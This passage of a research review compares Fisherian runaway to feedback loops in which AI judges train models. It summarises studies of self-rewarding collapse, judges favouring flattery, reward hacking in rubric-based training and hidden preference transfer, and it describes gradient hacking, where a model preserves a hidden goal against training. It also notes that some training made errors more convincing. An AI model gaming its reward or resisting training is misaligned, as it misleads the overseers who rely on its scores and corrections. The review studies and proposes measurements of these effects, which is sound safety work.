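| Llama 3, ordinary self-rewarding | 80.2 | 81.0 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3, CREAM | 80.2 | 81.7 | 83.4 |

CREAM prevented the collapse of Llama 2, but an external reward model that also had the correct answers raised Llama 2's score to 59.4. Checking for agreement between related judges removes random mistakes, which seem to have caused much of the damage here, but it doesn't remove mistakes that both judges make. If both prefer flattery, the method counts this as agreement and trains on that preference with full confidence.

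Other small self-judging models have stopped improving early. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), the length-adjusted win rate of a Llama 3 model that judged its own answers rose from 20.3 percent to 21.8, then fell to 16.9. The researchers suspect that reusing the same prompts in every round contributed to the fall.

Mathematics allows a better check, because the final answers are right or wrong. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a model judge individual steps of a solution instead of the whole. At each step the model wrote six possible continuations, compared them in pairs and kept the winner. Over three rounds, the average accuracy of a 7B model on six maths tests rose from 51.3 to 55.7 percent, and that of a 72B model from 55.9 to 60.6. Zhang and colleagues report that judging ability also tended to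 rise.

When the 72B model judged whole solutions, its average score fell from 58.5 to 55.8 percent in the last round. Nearly all of that drop came from two small competition tests, where it got six fewer questions right, so some apparent declines in self-rewarding may be noise. Maths accuracy is also a poor measure of stylistic quirks, because a judge can prefer correct steps while increasingly favouring a particular way of writing them.

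### When the reward is the model's own probability

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse a simplified loop in which the model never writes a verdict. An answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the latest model gives it, so the model rewards whatever it is already likely to write. Each round looks for the model that maximises

average reward − (1/β) × distance from the latest model

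The distance is the same measure used in the usual penalty for departing from a reference model. Here β multiplies the reward relative to the penalty, so it is the inverse of the penalty strength called β in earlier sections.

The formula for the best trained model multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(β × reward) and rescales the results. Because the reward is the logarithm of the old probability, this factor equals the old probability to the power β. Therefore

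new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + β)

Each round also raises the ratio of any two answers' probabilities to the power 1 + β, which multiplies their log-odds by 1 + β.

Now suppose the judge is fixed and keeps using the probabilities from the first round. The difference in reward between the two answers never changes, so each round adds the same amount, β times the original log-odds. After t rounds, the log-odds are the original value times

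- (1 + β)^t if the latest model is the judge
- 1 + tβ if the judge is fixed

Suppose a model can answer a question in only two ways and gives the first answer a probability of 60 percent, so its original log-odds are 0.405. With β at 0.1, either judge adds 0.041 to the log-odds in the first round. In the second round, the fixed judge adds 0.041 again, while the latest model adds 0.045.

| Rounds | First answer's share, latest model as judge | First answer's share, fixed judge |
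|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 61.0% | 61.0% |
| 10 | 74.1% | 69.2% |
| 20 | 93.9% | 77.1% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 83.5% |

The left-hand column shows a runaway feedback loop, because the judge's preference for the first answer grows with that answer's share. The gap between the judge's scores for the two answers starts at 0.405 in both cases. It stays there with the fixed judge but passes 1 by the tenth round with the inherited judge.

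The growth can be much faster than in this example. In Fu and colleagues' training loss, β sets the strength of the penalty, as is more usual, and the power becomes 1 + 1/β. With β at 0.1, one fully optimised round would multiply the log-odds by 11, and the first answer's probability would rise from 60 to 98.9 percent.

This loop affects complete answers in the same way as sampling at a low temperature and imitating the result, so it would eliminate most rare quirks. Its effect on a habit is hard to predict because it acts on individual answers. Suppose six wordings that offer further help have a probability of 10 percent each, and two wordings without the offer have 20 percent each. The offer starts out in 60 percent of answers. With β at 0.1, its share falls to 33 percent after ten rounds because each wording without it is more likely than any wording with it.

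### Internal consistency and truth

Fu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions and with enough samples and rounds, the loop produces a model that gives nearly all its probability to its own most likely answer on most prompts. Their bound depends on how unsure the starting model was, which they measure by averaging 1 divided by the probability of its most likely answer across prompts. A model that gives its most likely answer a 2 percent chance on every prompt would score 50. This score's influence shrinks exponentially as the rounds continue.

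They describe this as overcoming a poor starting model, but raising every probability to the same power doesn't change which answer is most likely. If the 60 percent answer in the example is wrong, the model becomes almost certain of a wrong answer.

Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". Elsewhere they present the result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases, but the formula does not support that claim if the bias already affects the model's most likely answer. The method can still help where a model's most likely answer is usually right. Fu and colleagues cite experiments on reasoning tasks in which this kind of reward outperformed trained reward models.

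A small change to the reward reverses what happens to rare habits. CREAM scores an answer by how much its probability has risen since the start, rather than by the probability itself. If each round fully optimised that score, with the latest model as the reference, the gap between a habit's current and original log-odds would grow by a constant factor each time.

Suppose the original model offers further help in 5 percent of answers, and the first stage of training raises this to 10 percent by multiplying the probability of every answer with an offer by the same factor. With a growth factor of 1.1, the rate reaches 27 percent after ten rounds and almost 100 percent after thirty. If the reward were instead the probability itself, and there were only one wording with an offer and one without, the rate would drop from 10 percent to 0.3 percent in ten rounds. A score based on change therefore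 amplifies whatever training changed first, as continual DPO did with the traits that Roe and colleagues implanted. CREAM uses only the rankings and ran for two rounds in the main experiments, so these figures illustrate the direction of the effect but not its speed.

### Judges that answer a prompt

Most self-rewarding systems ask the model for a verdict in words, and that verdict need not match the probabilities the model assigns when it generates text. For example, a model that often ends its answers with an offer of help may still mark down such an offer when asked to judge concision.

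Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of preference inside one model in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They trained Mistral 7B with Yuan and colleagues' method for three rounds. In each round they labelled the same pairs of answers twice, once with the model's prompted verdicts and once with the scores implied by DPO. The labels conflicted on 49.5 percent of new pairs in the first round, 50.3 percent in the second and 52.5 percent in the third, about as often as two unrelated judges would conflict.

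The prompted judge therefore did not behave even approximately as the 1 + β formula assumes. But the implied scores measure change from a reference model, so the comparison does not directly test a reward based on probability alone. A 7B model may also be such a poor judge that its verdicts are mostly noise. Awuni and colleagues found that judges favour text they find predictable, which gives the formula's assumption some support, so a better judge's behaviour could fall somewhere between what the formula assumes and what this judge did.

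Zhou and colleagues also tried to make the two preferences match. They penalised the model for inconsistent verdicts and applied DPO only to pairs on which both labels agreed, and they report a 14 percent improvement in the length-adjusted win rate. This change could affect a feedback loop in a way they did not study, because it ties the judge's verdicts more closely to the model's tendencies as a writer. That lets the judge's preference for a habit grow along with the habit in the model's writing. They did subtract a length penalty from the judge's scores, which limits one such preference.

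### Judges trained on another judge's verdicts

A judge can also inherit a preference directly, by training on an earlier judge's verdicts. Many developers build cheap judges this way, with GPT-4 as the teacher. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such judges pick up GPT-4's preference for its own answers.

Two copies of Mistral 7B were trained on the same comparisons, one with GPT-4's verdicts and written explanations and the other with GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Both were then tested on pairs in which GPT-4 wrote the worse answer, under instructions to include errors or drift off topic, and another model wrote the better one. The table shows how often each copy chose the better answer.

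| Training comparisons | GPT-3.5 Turbo as teacher | GPT-4 as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| First dataset, all pairs | 26.9% | 18.2% |
| First dataset, only pairs with identical verdicts | 23.0% | 18.0% |
| Second dataset, all pairs | 31.4% | 25.3% |
| Second dataset, only pairs with identical verdicts | 32.0% | 24.7% |

GPT-4's student agreed with people more often on two standard tests, so the extra errors on GPT-4's answers do not reflect worse judging in general.

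In the rows where the verdicts were identical, the two students learned the same choices, and only the explanations differed. Most of the gap remained in the first dataset, and all of it remained in the second. GPT-4's explanations often praised depth, citations and informativeness, qualities typical of its own writing. Checking every verdict against a second judge would not have removed this part of the bias.

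Both students did far worse than chance, which suggests that the flawed answers were attractive to any small judge. Part of the result could come from a preference for polished writing rather than for GPT-4 in particular. Liu and colleagues trained only one generation of students, so it is unclear whether the preference would weaken or grow if these students trained others.

### J-Zero takes its labels from elsewhere

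In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) designed a loop in which the judge changes every round but never learns from its own scores. One model, the Challenger, writes difficult tasks, and another, the Solver, learns to earn high scores from the judge on them. Both start from the same Qwen3 model, but the judge starts from a separate reward model, so it does not descend from the Solver.

The judge learns from two kinds of pairs, and how the answers were made determines which one counts as better:

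- The Solver's answer counts as better than the Challenger's answer to the same task, because only the Solver has trained to answer well.
- An answer assembled from solutions to smaller parts of the task counts as better than one the Solver wrote in a single attempt.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 check these assumptions in the run with a 4B model. It agreed with the first kind of label 88 percent of the time at the start and about 66 percent later, as the tasks became too hard for both models. It agreed with the second kind only 21 percent of the time in the first round, because the Solver could not yet solve the parts reliably. The judge was therefore learning from many wrong labels early on. Agreement with the second kind passed 50 percent in the fourth round and later reached 70 to 80 percent.

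Performance nevertheless rose in all ten rounds. A version with a frozen judge kept pace for about three rounds and then levelled off. It finished with an average of 16.4 on open-ended tasks and 52.7 on tasks with checkable answers, compared with 20.8 and 54.4 for the full method. The changing judge also improved on RM-Bench, a separate test of reward models.

This design keeps the judge's scores out of its training labels, which removes the most direct way for the judge to reinforce its own quirks, but an indirect way remains. Suppose the judge slightly favours bold text. The Solver learns to use more of it, while the Challenger has no such incentive, so the Solver's answers end up with more bold text than the Challenger's. Because the labels mark the Solver's answer as better, the judge then learns to favour bold text even more.

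The second kind of pair could introduce a bias toward length, since an answer assembled from several parts tends to be longer than a single attempt. The rule itself would cause this bias, even if the judge had no initial preference for longer answers. Opus 4.8's agreement with the labels could not rule out either effect, because Opus may also prefer long or heavily formatted answers.

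## Whether the conditions for runaway hold in AI feedback

In J-Zero, the judge could favour bold text more as the model used more of it, even though the judge never trained on its own scores. Such a link leads to runaway only if it is strong enough relative to the forces holding the habit back. Lande's condition makes this comparison for ornaments, and each part of it has a counterpart in AI feedback.

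| Sexual selection | AI feedback | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the ornament | Frequency of the habit | z |
| Mating preference | The judge's liking for the habit | y |
| Strength of mate choice | How far training moves the model per unit of liking | s |
| Survival cost of the ornament | Pull of human data and quality checks | c |
| B/G, the rise in preference per unit of ornament | Coupling | k |
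| Cost of being choosy | Outside correction of the judge | m |

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) showed that a model's habit changes during reinforcement learning according to the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes a population's average trait, such as the size of an ornament. The change equals the covariance between the habit and the factor by which training multiplies each answer's probability. If 5 percent of answers offer further help and training multiplies their probability by 1.2, the rate rises by one percentage point.

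The researchers tested the equation on a small Qwen model that solved multiple-choice arithmetic problems, each with a hint such as "Another person suggested D." The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When at least half the training hints were right, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test after training, and estimates from the equation closely tracked the change. But the equation holds for any training that shifts probability between answers, so it describes ordinary amplification as well as runaway. The reward was also fixed, so nothing in the experiment corresponds to a growing preference.

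### A two-variable model

The following model is an illustration devised for this text, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. Here z is the rise in the habit's log-odds above their original level, so it can keep growing even though the habit's rate cannot pass 100 percent. In each generation

u = s·y − c·z

change in z = u

change in y = k·u

The judge's liking pushes the habit up by s·y, and human data and quality checks pull it back by c·z. The next judge's liking then rises by k for each unit that the habit rises. In the next generation the push is larger by sk·u and the pull is larger by c·u, so

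next u = (1 + sk − c)·u

The steps get larger only if k exceeds c/s. This is Lande's condition with coupling in place of B/G.

If s is 0.5 and c is 0.2, the threshold for k is 0.4. The table starts with z at 0 and y at 1.

| Generation | Habit, k = 0 | Habit, k = 0.2 | Habit, k = 0.6 | Liking, k = 0.2 | Liking, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
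| 10 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 8.0 | 1.7 | 5.8 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 28.6 | 1.9 | 18.2 |
| Long run | 2.5 | 5 | no limit | 2 | no limit |

With k at 0, the judge is effectively fixed, and a habit that began in 5 percent of answers settles at 39 percent. With k at 0.2, the judge's preference for the habit doubles and the habit settles at 89 percent, but each step is smaller than the last. With k at 0.6, u grows by 10 percent a generation.

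Now suppose that outside correction, such as retraining on human labels, removes a share m of the judge's liking in each generation. The change in y becomes k·u − m·y, and runaway requires

sk > 1 − (1 − c)(1 − m)

With m at 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.36. When k is 0.6, sk is only 0.3, so the runaway stops. The habit rises to about 2.1 in the seventh generation, then falls and settles at its original level after some shrinking swings. Correcting a fifth of the judge's liking each time is therefore enough in this example, but it would fail if k were above 0.72.

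### Evidence on coupling

The self-rewarding loop that Fu and colleagues analysed is an extreme case. Its judge scores an answer by the logarithm of the model's own probability, so with two possible answers the habit and the liking are the same quantity. k is therefore 1, c is 0, and any s above zero causes a runaway. Judges that give verdicts in words are unlikely to come close to this, since Zhou and colleagues found such verdicts conflicted with the model's implied preferences about half the time.

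No one seems to have measured k in a loop where the judge descends from the trained model. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) came closest with *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, which tested whether a model that learns to write more predictably also comes to prefer predictable writing as a judge. They followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo 2 and Zephyr, from pretraining through imitation of example answers to DPO. At each stage, each model wrote short stories and compared 200 pairs of stories from the other family.

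The trained models wrote clearly more predictable stories than the pretrained models. Measured with a model from the other family, surprise per word or part of a word was 7 to 9 percent lower for OLMo 2 and 24 to 25 percent lower for Zephyr. When the trained models judged which of two stories was better, their preference for the more predictable one hardly changed, and no estimated increase reached one percentage point. The experiment used only ten story prompts, so it could have missed an increase of up to about 5 points on the pairs that differed most.

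This weakens the idea that preference training automatically strengthens a judge's preference for predictable text. However, the judges never judged writing from their own model family, so the study could have missed a growing preference for that family's style. Each pair also compared stories from two different training stages, so a preference for predictable stories would be hard to distinguish from a preference for stories from later stages.

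Other preferences did grow. When asked which story was better, Zephyr's judge favoured longer stories more than twice as strongly after DPO as before any of this training. OLMo 2's judge instead favoured shorter stories more strongly, so coupling may vary between habits and between models. These figures do not give a value for k, partly because the researchers cut stories off at a maximum length, which obscured changes in the models' own preferred lengths. The best sign of strong coupling is still the meta-judge, whose preference for higher scores grew sharply after one round of training.

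An earlier result also looked like coupling. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) trained models to recognise their own summaries and found that the models that did this better also favoured their own summaries more strongly. But for individual pairs of summaries, the correlation between recognising a summary and preferring it did not meaningfully rise as recognition improved. Roytburg and colleagues later showed how judging errors can make models appear to prefer their own output in such tests.

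A judge that prefers its own answers may be responding more to their style than to their authorship. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), rewriting answers in a different style cut the measured self-preference of Llama 3.1 8B from 18.7 to 7.2 percent, and that of the 70B version from 3.3 to 1.4 percent. Preference training changes style easily, so a judge's preference for a style could feed a loop even if the judge didn't particularly favor its own work.

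That taste may be common to many models. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 choices between descriptions written by people and by language models. Five models served as both writers and judges. For products, every model judge chose GPT-4's description 77 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for human judges. The models favoured their own descriptions over other models' by only 1.9 percentage points more than expected, which was within the margin of error. These were older models, and Ansari and colleagues found clearer self-preference in newer ones. But if models share most of the preference for model-written text, switching to another company's judge would not remove it.

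Direct comparisons of fixed and inherited judges provide little evidence about particular quirks. Stranges and Yang (2026), in *What Is Missing*, trained Llama 3 8B with a judge that described what each answer lacked. The training error fell by 0.0059 when the judge was a frozen copy of the model and by 0.0033 when the judge changed along with the model. They suspect that a changing judge gives less stable targets, which would make a runaway less likely, but they did not track any individual preference.

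Liu (2026), in *Multimodal Evaluator Preference Collapse*, reports almost no coupling when agents evaluated themselves and strong coupling when another model evaluated them. Coupling in that paper means that preferences acquired on text tasks affect choices on image tasks, or the reverse, so the result does not show whether a judge's preferences follow a model's habits.

### The pull back towards ordinary answers

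The value of c depends heavily on where each generation starts. If every generation restarts from the original model, all the earlier change disappears and c is 1. In the example, this raises the threshold for k from 0.4 to 2. This helps explain why the traits that Roe and colleagues implanted usually stopped growing when each cycle restarted.

Human feedback reduces a habit only if people rate it lower than the AI judge does. According to research summarised in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), people overestimate how factual assertive answers are and prefer answers that agree with them. The same research found that human and model judges share several such biases. Human feedback may therefore do little to reduce flattery and confident wording. It could do more to reduce a habit like ChatGPT's mentions of goblins, which users found odd.

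Retraining a judge on more human data can reduce its excess preference for a style. *WorldPM* (2025), a study of large preference models, found that the models relied on stylistic features more than people did, but less so as the data and the models grew. The models quickly learned the majority preference for style and spent most of their training learning from the exceptions. People also liked these features, so more human data would bring a judge's preference closer to theirs instead of removing it. If people liked the example habit half as much as the first judge did, correction towards their preference would leave the habit in about 16 percent of answers, still above its original 5 percent.

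Checks against known answers counter a judge's quirks much more strongly. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes self-play training in which a judge rewarded answers without access to the correct ones. The training made a model's errors more convincing, and judges from other model families missed them too. Rewarding exact matches with the correct answers removed this effect. The judge also rejected almost all the convincing errors when it had to commit to its own answer first. Neither method works for stylistic choices that have no correct answer, such as how many headings an essay should have.

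These results show where the pull is likely to be strong or weak, but they don't give values for c. Without c and s, we could not tell whether a loop was beyond the threshold, even if we had measured k.

### How many generations a loop runs

In the example with k at 0.6, u takes about seven generations to double. After three generations, a habit that began at 5 percent would reach 15 percent with a fixed judge, 17 percent with k at 0.2 and 22 percent with k at 0.6. Most self-rewarding experiments ran for two to four rounds, so they could easily have missed a runaway of this strength. J-Zero ran for ten rounds, but its judge learned from other labels.

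Counting named models or rounds can also mislead, because some systems update the judge throughout a single round of reinforcement learning. Splitting one generation into a hundred small updates divides both s and c by about a hundred, which leaves the threshold c/s the same and spreads the 10 percent growth over the hundred updates. The total amount of training under an inherited judge therefore matters more than the number of product releases.

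In principle, a slow runaway could continue over a long line of releases, but developers change data, instructions and training methods between models. A habit grows consistently only if the link between the habit and the judge's preference for it survives these changes.

### Culturally learned preferences

Genes are a poor model for preferences acquired through training, but biologists have also studied preferences that people learn by watching one another. *Cultural sexual selection in monogamous human populations* (Nakahashi, 2017) models a population in which people choose mates by a trait, such as a style of dress, and can change both the trait and the preference by learning. Everyone observes the average trait of people who found mates and of those who did not, and uses both averages to form an ideal for the next season. Practical limits pull the trait itself back towards its plain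 form.

The parameter b is the weight that choosers give to the popular trait. If popular people average 12 on some trait and unpopular people average 10, a chooser with b at 1 takes 12 as the ideal. With b at 1.4, the ideal is 12.8, which is beyond the popular average.

In the model, the plain trait is stable whenever both sexes form ideals between the current average and the popular average. Copying successful people is therefore not enough to cause exaggeration, which requires either a strong aversion to unpopular people or an unusually high tolerance of them. With the settings in one of Nakahashi's figures, the plain trait becomes unstable once b exceeds about 1.35, whatever the other sex does.

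Choosers with a high b avoid the unpopular trait. The closest parallel in AI feedback is the judge in meta-rewarding, which DPO pushes away from its own rejected judgments. A judge trained only to imitate good judgments is less likely to go beyond them.

Nakahashi found that exaggeration is more likely with cultural traits and preferences than with genetic ones, because inheritance limits how far a genetic trait can move in a generation. AI training has no such biological limit, although a penalty for departing from the reference model can similarly restrict how far the model moves.

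In some of these cases, the trait and the preference swing back and forth more and more widely instead of growing in one direction. The two-variable model does this with m at 0.2 when sk is between 0.36 and 0.8. Correction lags behind the trait, so the judge's preference overshoots in both directions. A developer who saw the trait fade for several generations might wrongly conclude that the loop was stable.

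### Where the analogy is weak

A peahen's preference and a peacock's train depend largely on different genes, and mate choice has to keep rebuilding the association between them. In a language model, the same weights produce both the answers and the judgments, so copying the weights copies both. This could make the association between preference and trait more durable in models.

Kim and Choi (2026) provide some evidence in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* that a shared origin matters. They made a judge prefer a particular animal, then had it score lists of invented syllables or numbers from the model being trained, using the probability it assigned to each list as the score. The lists did not name the animal. In 17 of 48 combinations of model, animal and method, the trained model's preference moved measurably towards the judge's animal. The effects were small. In one example from the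 paper, the shift changed the relative probability of two animals' names by about 7 percent.

They detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family. They explain that such a judge's scores do reflect its liking for an animal, but it favours different strings, which do not move the trained model towards that animal. An inherited judge would be very closely related to the model it trains, so it might pass on hidden preferences that an unrelated judge would not. The experiment covered only one generation and did not use the trained models as judges.

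Sharing weights does not guarantee strong coupling, though. Nik Khah and Bahreini's models used the same weights to write and to judge, but their writing changed far more than their preference for predictable stories.

Runaway also needs variation. *Beauty beacon* (2023) notes that "the choosy females need something to select from". In animals, mutation and recombination supply that variation, but in AI training it comes from differences between sampled answers, which disappear as a habit becomes universal. The two-variable model leaves out this limit by keeping s constant. The limit would affect a habit that can always go further, such as length, less than one that is either present or absent.

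Developers can also replace a judge, which a species cannot do with its females. But this helps only if the test they use to choose the new judge can detect the quirk, and measuring overall agreement with people may not detect it.

Extreme habits usually damage an answer, which makes the pull c stronger as the habit grows. In a follow-up, Nik Khah and Bahreini made Zephyr's stories less predictable by raising the sampling temperature. They then rated four of these stories and four ordinary ones for coherence, without knowing which were which. The altered stories scored 2, 3, 4 and 4 out of 5, while the ordinary ones all scored 5. In one altered story, a map showed a river that had not existed for centuries, but a character then asked how the river could be missing from the map. A loop that kept pushing this way would soon produce obvious failures, much as the most optimistic models did in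 Roe and colleagues' study.

But a judge does not always penalise incoherence. When asked which of two texts was more creative, one version of Zephyr chose a story's words in scrambled order over the original story 87 percent of the time. When asked which was "better", it chose the original 88 percent of the time. Whether a runaway stops when the text becomes incoherent could therefore depend on the judge's instructions. Some habits, such as flattery, can also become extreme while the text stays fluent.

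### Fisherian runaway and gradient hacking

*Is Fisherian runaway gradient hacking?* (Kidd, 2022) compares Fisher's process with a different problem in AI safety. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts their parameters in the direction that most improves a training score. *Gradient hacking*, the post that set out the term, describes a model with a hidden goal that deliberately behaves so that these adjustments preserve the goal. For example, the model might make itself perform much worse whenever training starts to change that goal.

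Kidd answers no to the title's question, because no agent directs sexual selection towards an ornament, but he does see a resemblance. In his account, a large tail can begin as a rough sign of fitness that females can easily observe. Selecting for that sign then steers evolution away from smaller tails that would be better for survival. If predators became more common or food scarcer, the peacocks would do worse than their plainer ancestors, just as an AI system trained on a poor proxy may fail in new conditions.

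He also lists ways gradient descent differs from evolution. It has no population of competing individuals, and he expects it to be less noisy and less likely to get stuck at a poor solution. He concludes that the main training pressure should be stronger than any inner process that favours a proxy, which corresponds to making c larger than sk in the two-variable model. He warns against assuming that a common trait in an AI system must serve a purpose.

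A reader questioned whether Fisher's process produces positive feedback at all. Suppose the best trait value for survival is 0, but females currently prefer males at 0.5. If only having attractive sons mattered, a female should choose a male at 0.5, because that is what other females prefer. Survival matters too, so the best choice lies between 0 and 0.5, and the preference should shrink toward 0. Kidd replied that a larger trait might remain a good sign of fitness under the conditions the animals face, and that strong selection might also have enough momentum to continue temporarily, for several generations after the trait becomes harmful.

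The objection holds for females that have a fixed ideal and adjust it to benefit their offspring. In Lande's model, though, the preference rises through its genetic association with the ornament. A fixed ideal still makes runaway harder because, as with Lande's absolute preferences, it adds 1 to the threshold, raising it from 0.4 to 1.4 in the two-variable model. A judge that prefers answers of about 200 words is therefore much less likely to cause a runaway than one that always prefers the longer answer.

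### When people's preferences follow the model

Human feedback limits a quirk only if people's preferences stay independent of the model. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them with apparent authority and then learn them again from the people they have influenced, until a false belief becomes entrenched.

Their mathematical model has N − 1 people and one language model, all estimating the same quantity. Each person makes noisy observations and also learns from the language model, which learns from everyone's current beliefs. People treat the language model's view as independent evidence even though it partly reflects their own, so they count the same evidence again and again. If the language model gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁ and each person gives the language model's belief a weight of λ₂, false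 beliefs become permanent when

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

The left-hand side is the factor by which old confidence grows as it passes from people to the language model and back. When it exceeds 1, confidence in old beliefs outgrows the effect of new observations. With 100 people, the loop reaches this threshold when both weights are 0.1, although the researchers note that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows. Lande's condition also compares a loop's gain with a threshold. But here confidence grows without limit while the belief itself settles on a value, so the process does not produce an ever more extreme habit.

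The researchers also simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 nano, which held opinions on four contested topics and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had read all their opinions. On every topic, the copies' opinions gathered near one extreme. But because language models played all the roles, the result may partly reflect GPT-4.1 nano's own tendencies.

Evidence from real users is mixed. In records of 837,989 ChatGPT conversations, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages fell over time for GPT-4 but rose for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downwards after three model updates. Among the heaviest users, updates appeared to reduce variety on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary because other changes over time could have contributed.

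*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies tastes instead of beliefs. It extends Ferbach and colleagues' loop so that users' preferences move towards the model's average output after each round. If each model trains only on answers that users selected, an answer with a large enough initial advantage takes over, and users come to prefer it. Preferences have a fixed maximum strength in this setup, so they lock in instead of growing forever.

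If every round includes enough original data, the loop reaches the same end point wherever it starts. Under the researchers' bound, one round of selection could magnify the difference between two models more than sixfold. A guarantee based on that bound therefore requires selected answers to make up less than a sixth of the training data, with original data making up the rest. A loop with a larger share of selected answers could still be stable.

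Whether people's preferences move this way in practice is less clear. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes hiring experiments in which people working with a moderately biased AI system mirrored its racial preferences almost exactly. The paper argues that such decisions can enter later training data and make biases compound across generations. The experiments are evidence that people copy a bias, but not that it grows over several models. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that text from language models already affects the criteria people apply to scientific papers in AI.

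*PRISM-X* (2026) found more stable preferences. In September 2025 it resurveyed people who had described in late 2023 how they wanted AI to behave. The share who used AI daily had risen from 5.3 to 32.3 percent, yet 92 percent agreed that their old statement still reflected their preferences. People may readily endorse their own earlier words, and someone who still asks for "clear answers" may have changed their idea of what a clear answer looks like. Asking people to choose again between the same pairs of answers would test more directly whether their preferences had changed.

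## Measuring the loop and interrupting it

The same test works for an AI judge. If each generation's judge compares the same pairs of answers, any change in the verdicts must come from the judge. Combining these verdicts with a count of how often the habit appears in the model's own writing can distinguish copying, growth to a limit and runaway growth.

### What to record in each generation

The two answers in a pair should differ only in the habit. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made such pairs by having a language model rewrite an answer to add a habit, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites, not the original, so any traces of rewriting should be in both. For habits other than length, *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) also excludes pairs in which the worse answer is more than twice as long as the better one.

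People have to judge the pairs as well, because a preference that people share may not be a quirk. For each habit, Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three human votes on each of 100 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the more flattering version about 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Models chose answers with lists even more often, in 89.5 percent of pairs, but people mostly liked the lists too.

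A developer also needs a second line of models that starts from the same point but keeps the first judge unchanged. If the habit spreads further in the main line, the difference is due to either the changing judge or chance. A third line, trained on randomly chosen answers, would show how much the habit changes through inheritance alone. A judge from an unrelated model family should compare the same pairs, and so should a new sample of people in each generation, in case people's tastes are shifting toward the models' output.

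The table shows invented results. "Preference" is the share of pairs in which that generation's judge chooses the version with the habit, so 50 percent would be neutral.

| Pattern | Measure | Start | Gen. 1 | Gen. 2 | Gen. 3 | Gen. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Habit | 10% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| | Preference | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Growth to a limit, constant preference | Habit | 10% | 20% | 26% | 28% | 29% |
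| | Preference | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Growth to a limit, rising preference | Habit | 10% | 20% | 29% | 35% | 39% |
| | Preference | 60% | 62% | 63% | 64% | 64% |
| Runaway | Habit | 10% | 20% | 46% | 84% | 99% |
| | Preference | 60% | 70% | 82% | 93% | 98% |

The last three patterns come from the two-variable model with s = 2 and c = 0.6, for which the threshold for runaway is a coupling of 0.3. Their couplings are 0, 0.1 and 0.55, respectively.

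After one generation the habit is at 20 percent in all three, and only the preference differs. The preference rises even when the coupling is 0.1, so a rise alone doesn't show a runaway. Each rise has to be larger than the last, which is hard to see in percentages near 100. In log-odds, the preference in the runaway rises by 0.45, 0.67, 1.00 and 1.51, while with a coupling of 0.1 it rises by 0.08, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. Dividing each rise in preference by the rise in the habit's log-odds gives an estimate of the coupling.

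Small samples would make these differences hard to detect. For a preference rate near 60 percent, the standard error is about 5 percentage points with 100 pairs and about 1.5 with 1,000. Researchers could also make the effect easier to see by planting a quirk of known strength in the first judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed that plants biases in this way to study how training exploits them.

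### Why two overall scores are not enough

A cheaper method is to score the model's answers throughout training with both the training judge and a stronger outside judge. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this every 20 steps in *Rubric Dropout*, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the outside judge. On a set of medical questions, Claude's score for the model peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72 percent. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points.

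Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge would shift its curve by a constant and so could not make the curves diverge. That holds for a bias that adds the same amount to every answer, but a fixed preference for bold text raises the average score more as bold text becomes more common, so it can also make the curves diverge. GPT-4o-mini never changed in these runs, so its preference as a judge could not have grown. Diverging scores are a useful warning, but only matched pairs can show whether the preference itself is growing.

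In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how often GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected a rubric criterion that the training judge had just begun to credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, that rate rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions, while with gpt-oss-120b it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. The mix of mistakes barely changed during training, so the trained models were exploiting the same weaknesses more often.

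### Panels of judges

Averaging the scores of a panel of judges can dilute a quirk that only one of them has. If one of five judges adds 0.3 to the reward for a habit and the others are neutral, the average added reward is 0.06. Averaging doesn't dilute a quirk that all the judges share, so a panel is less useful the more often its members make the same mistakes.

Researchers summarise this with an effective number of judges:

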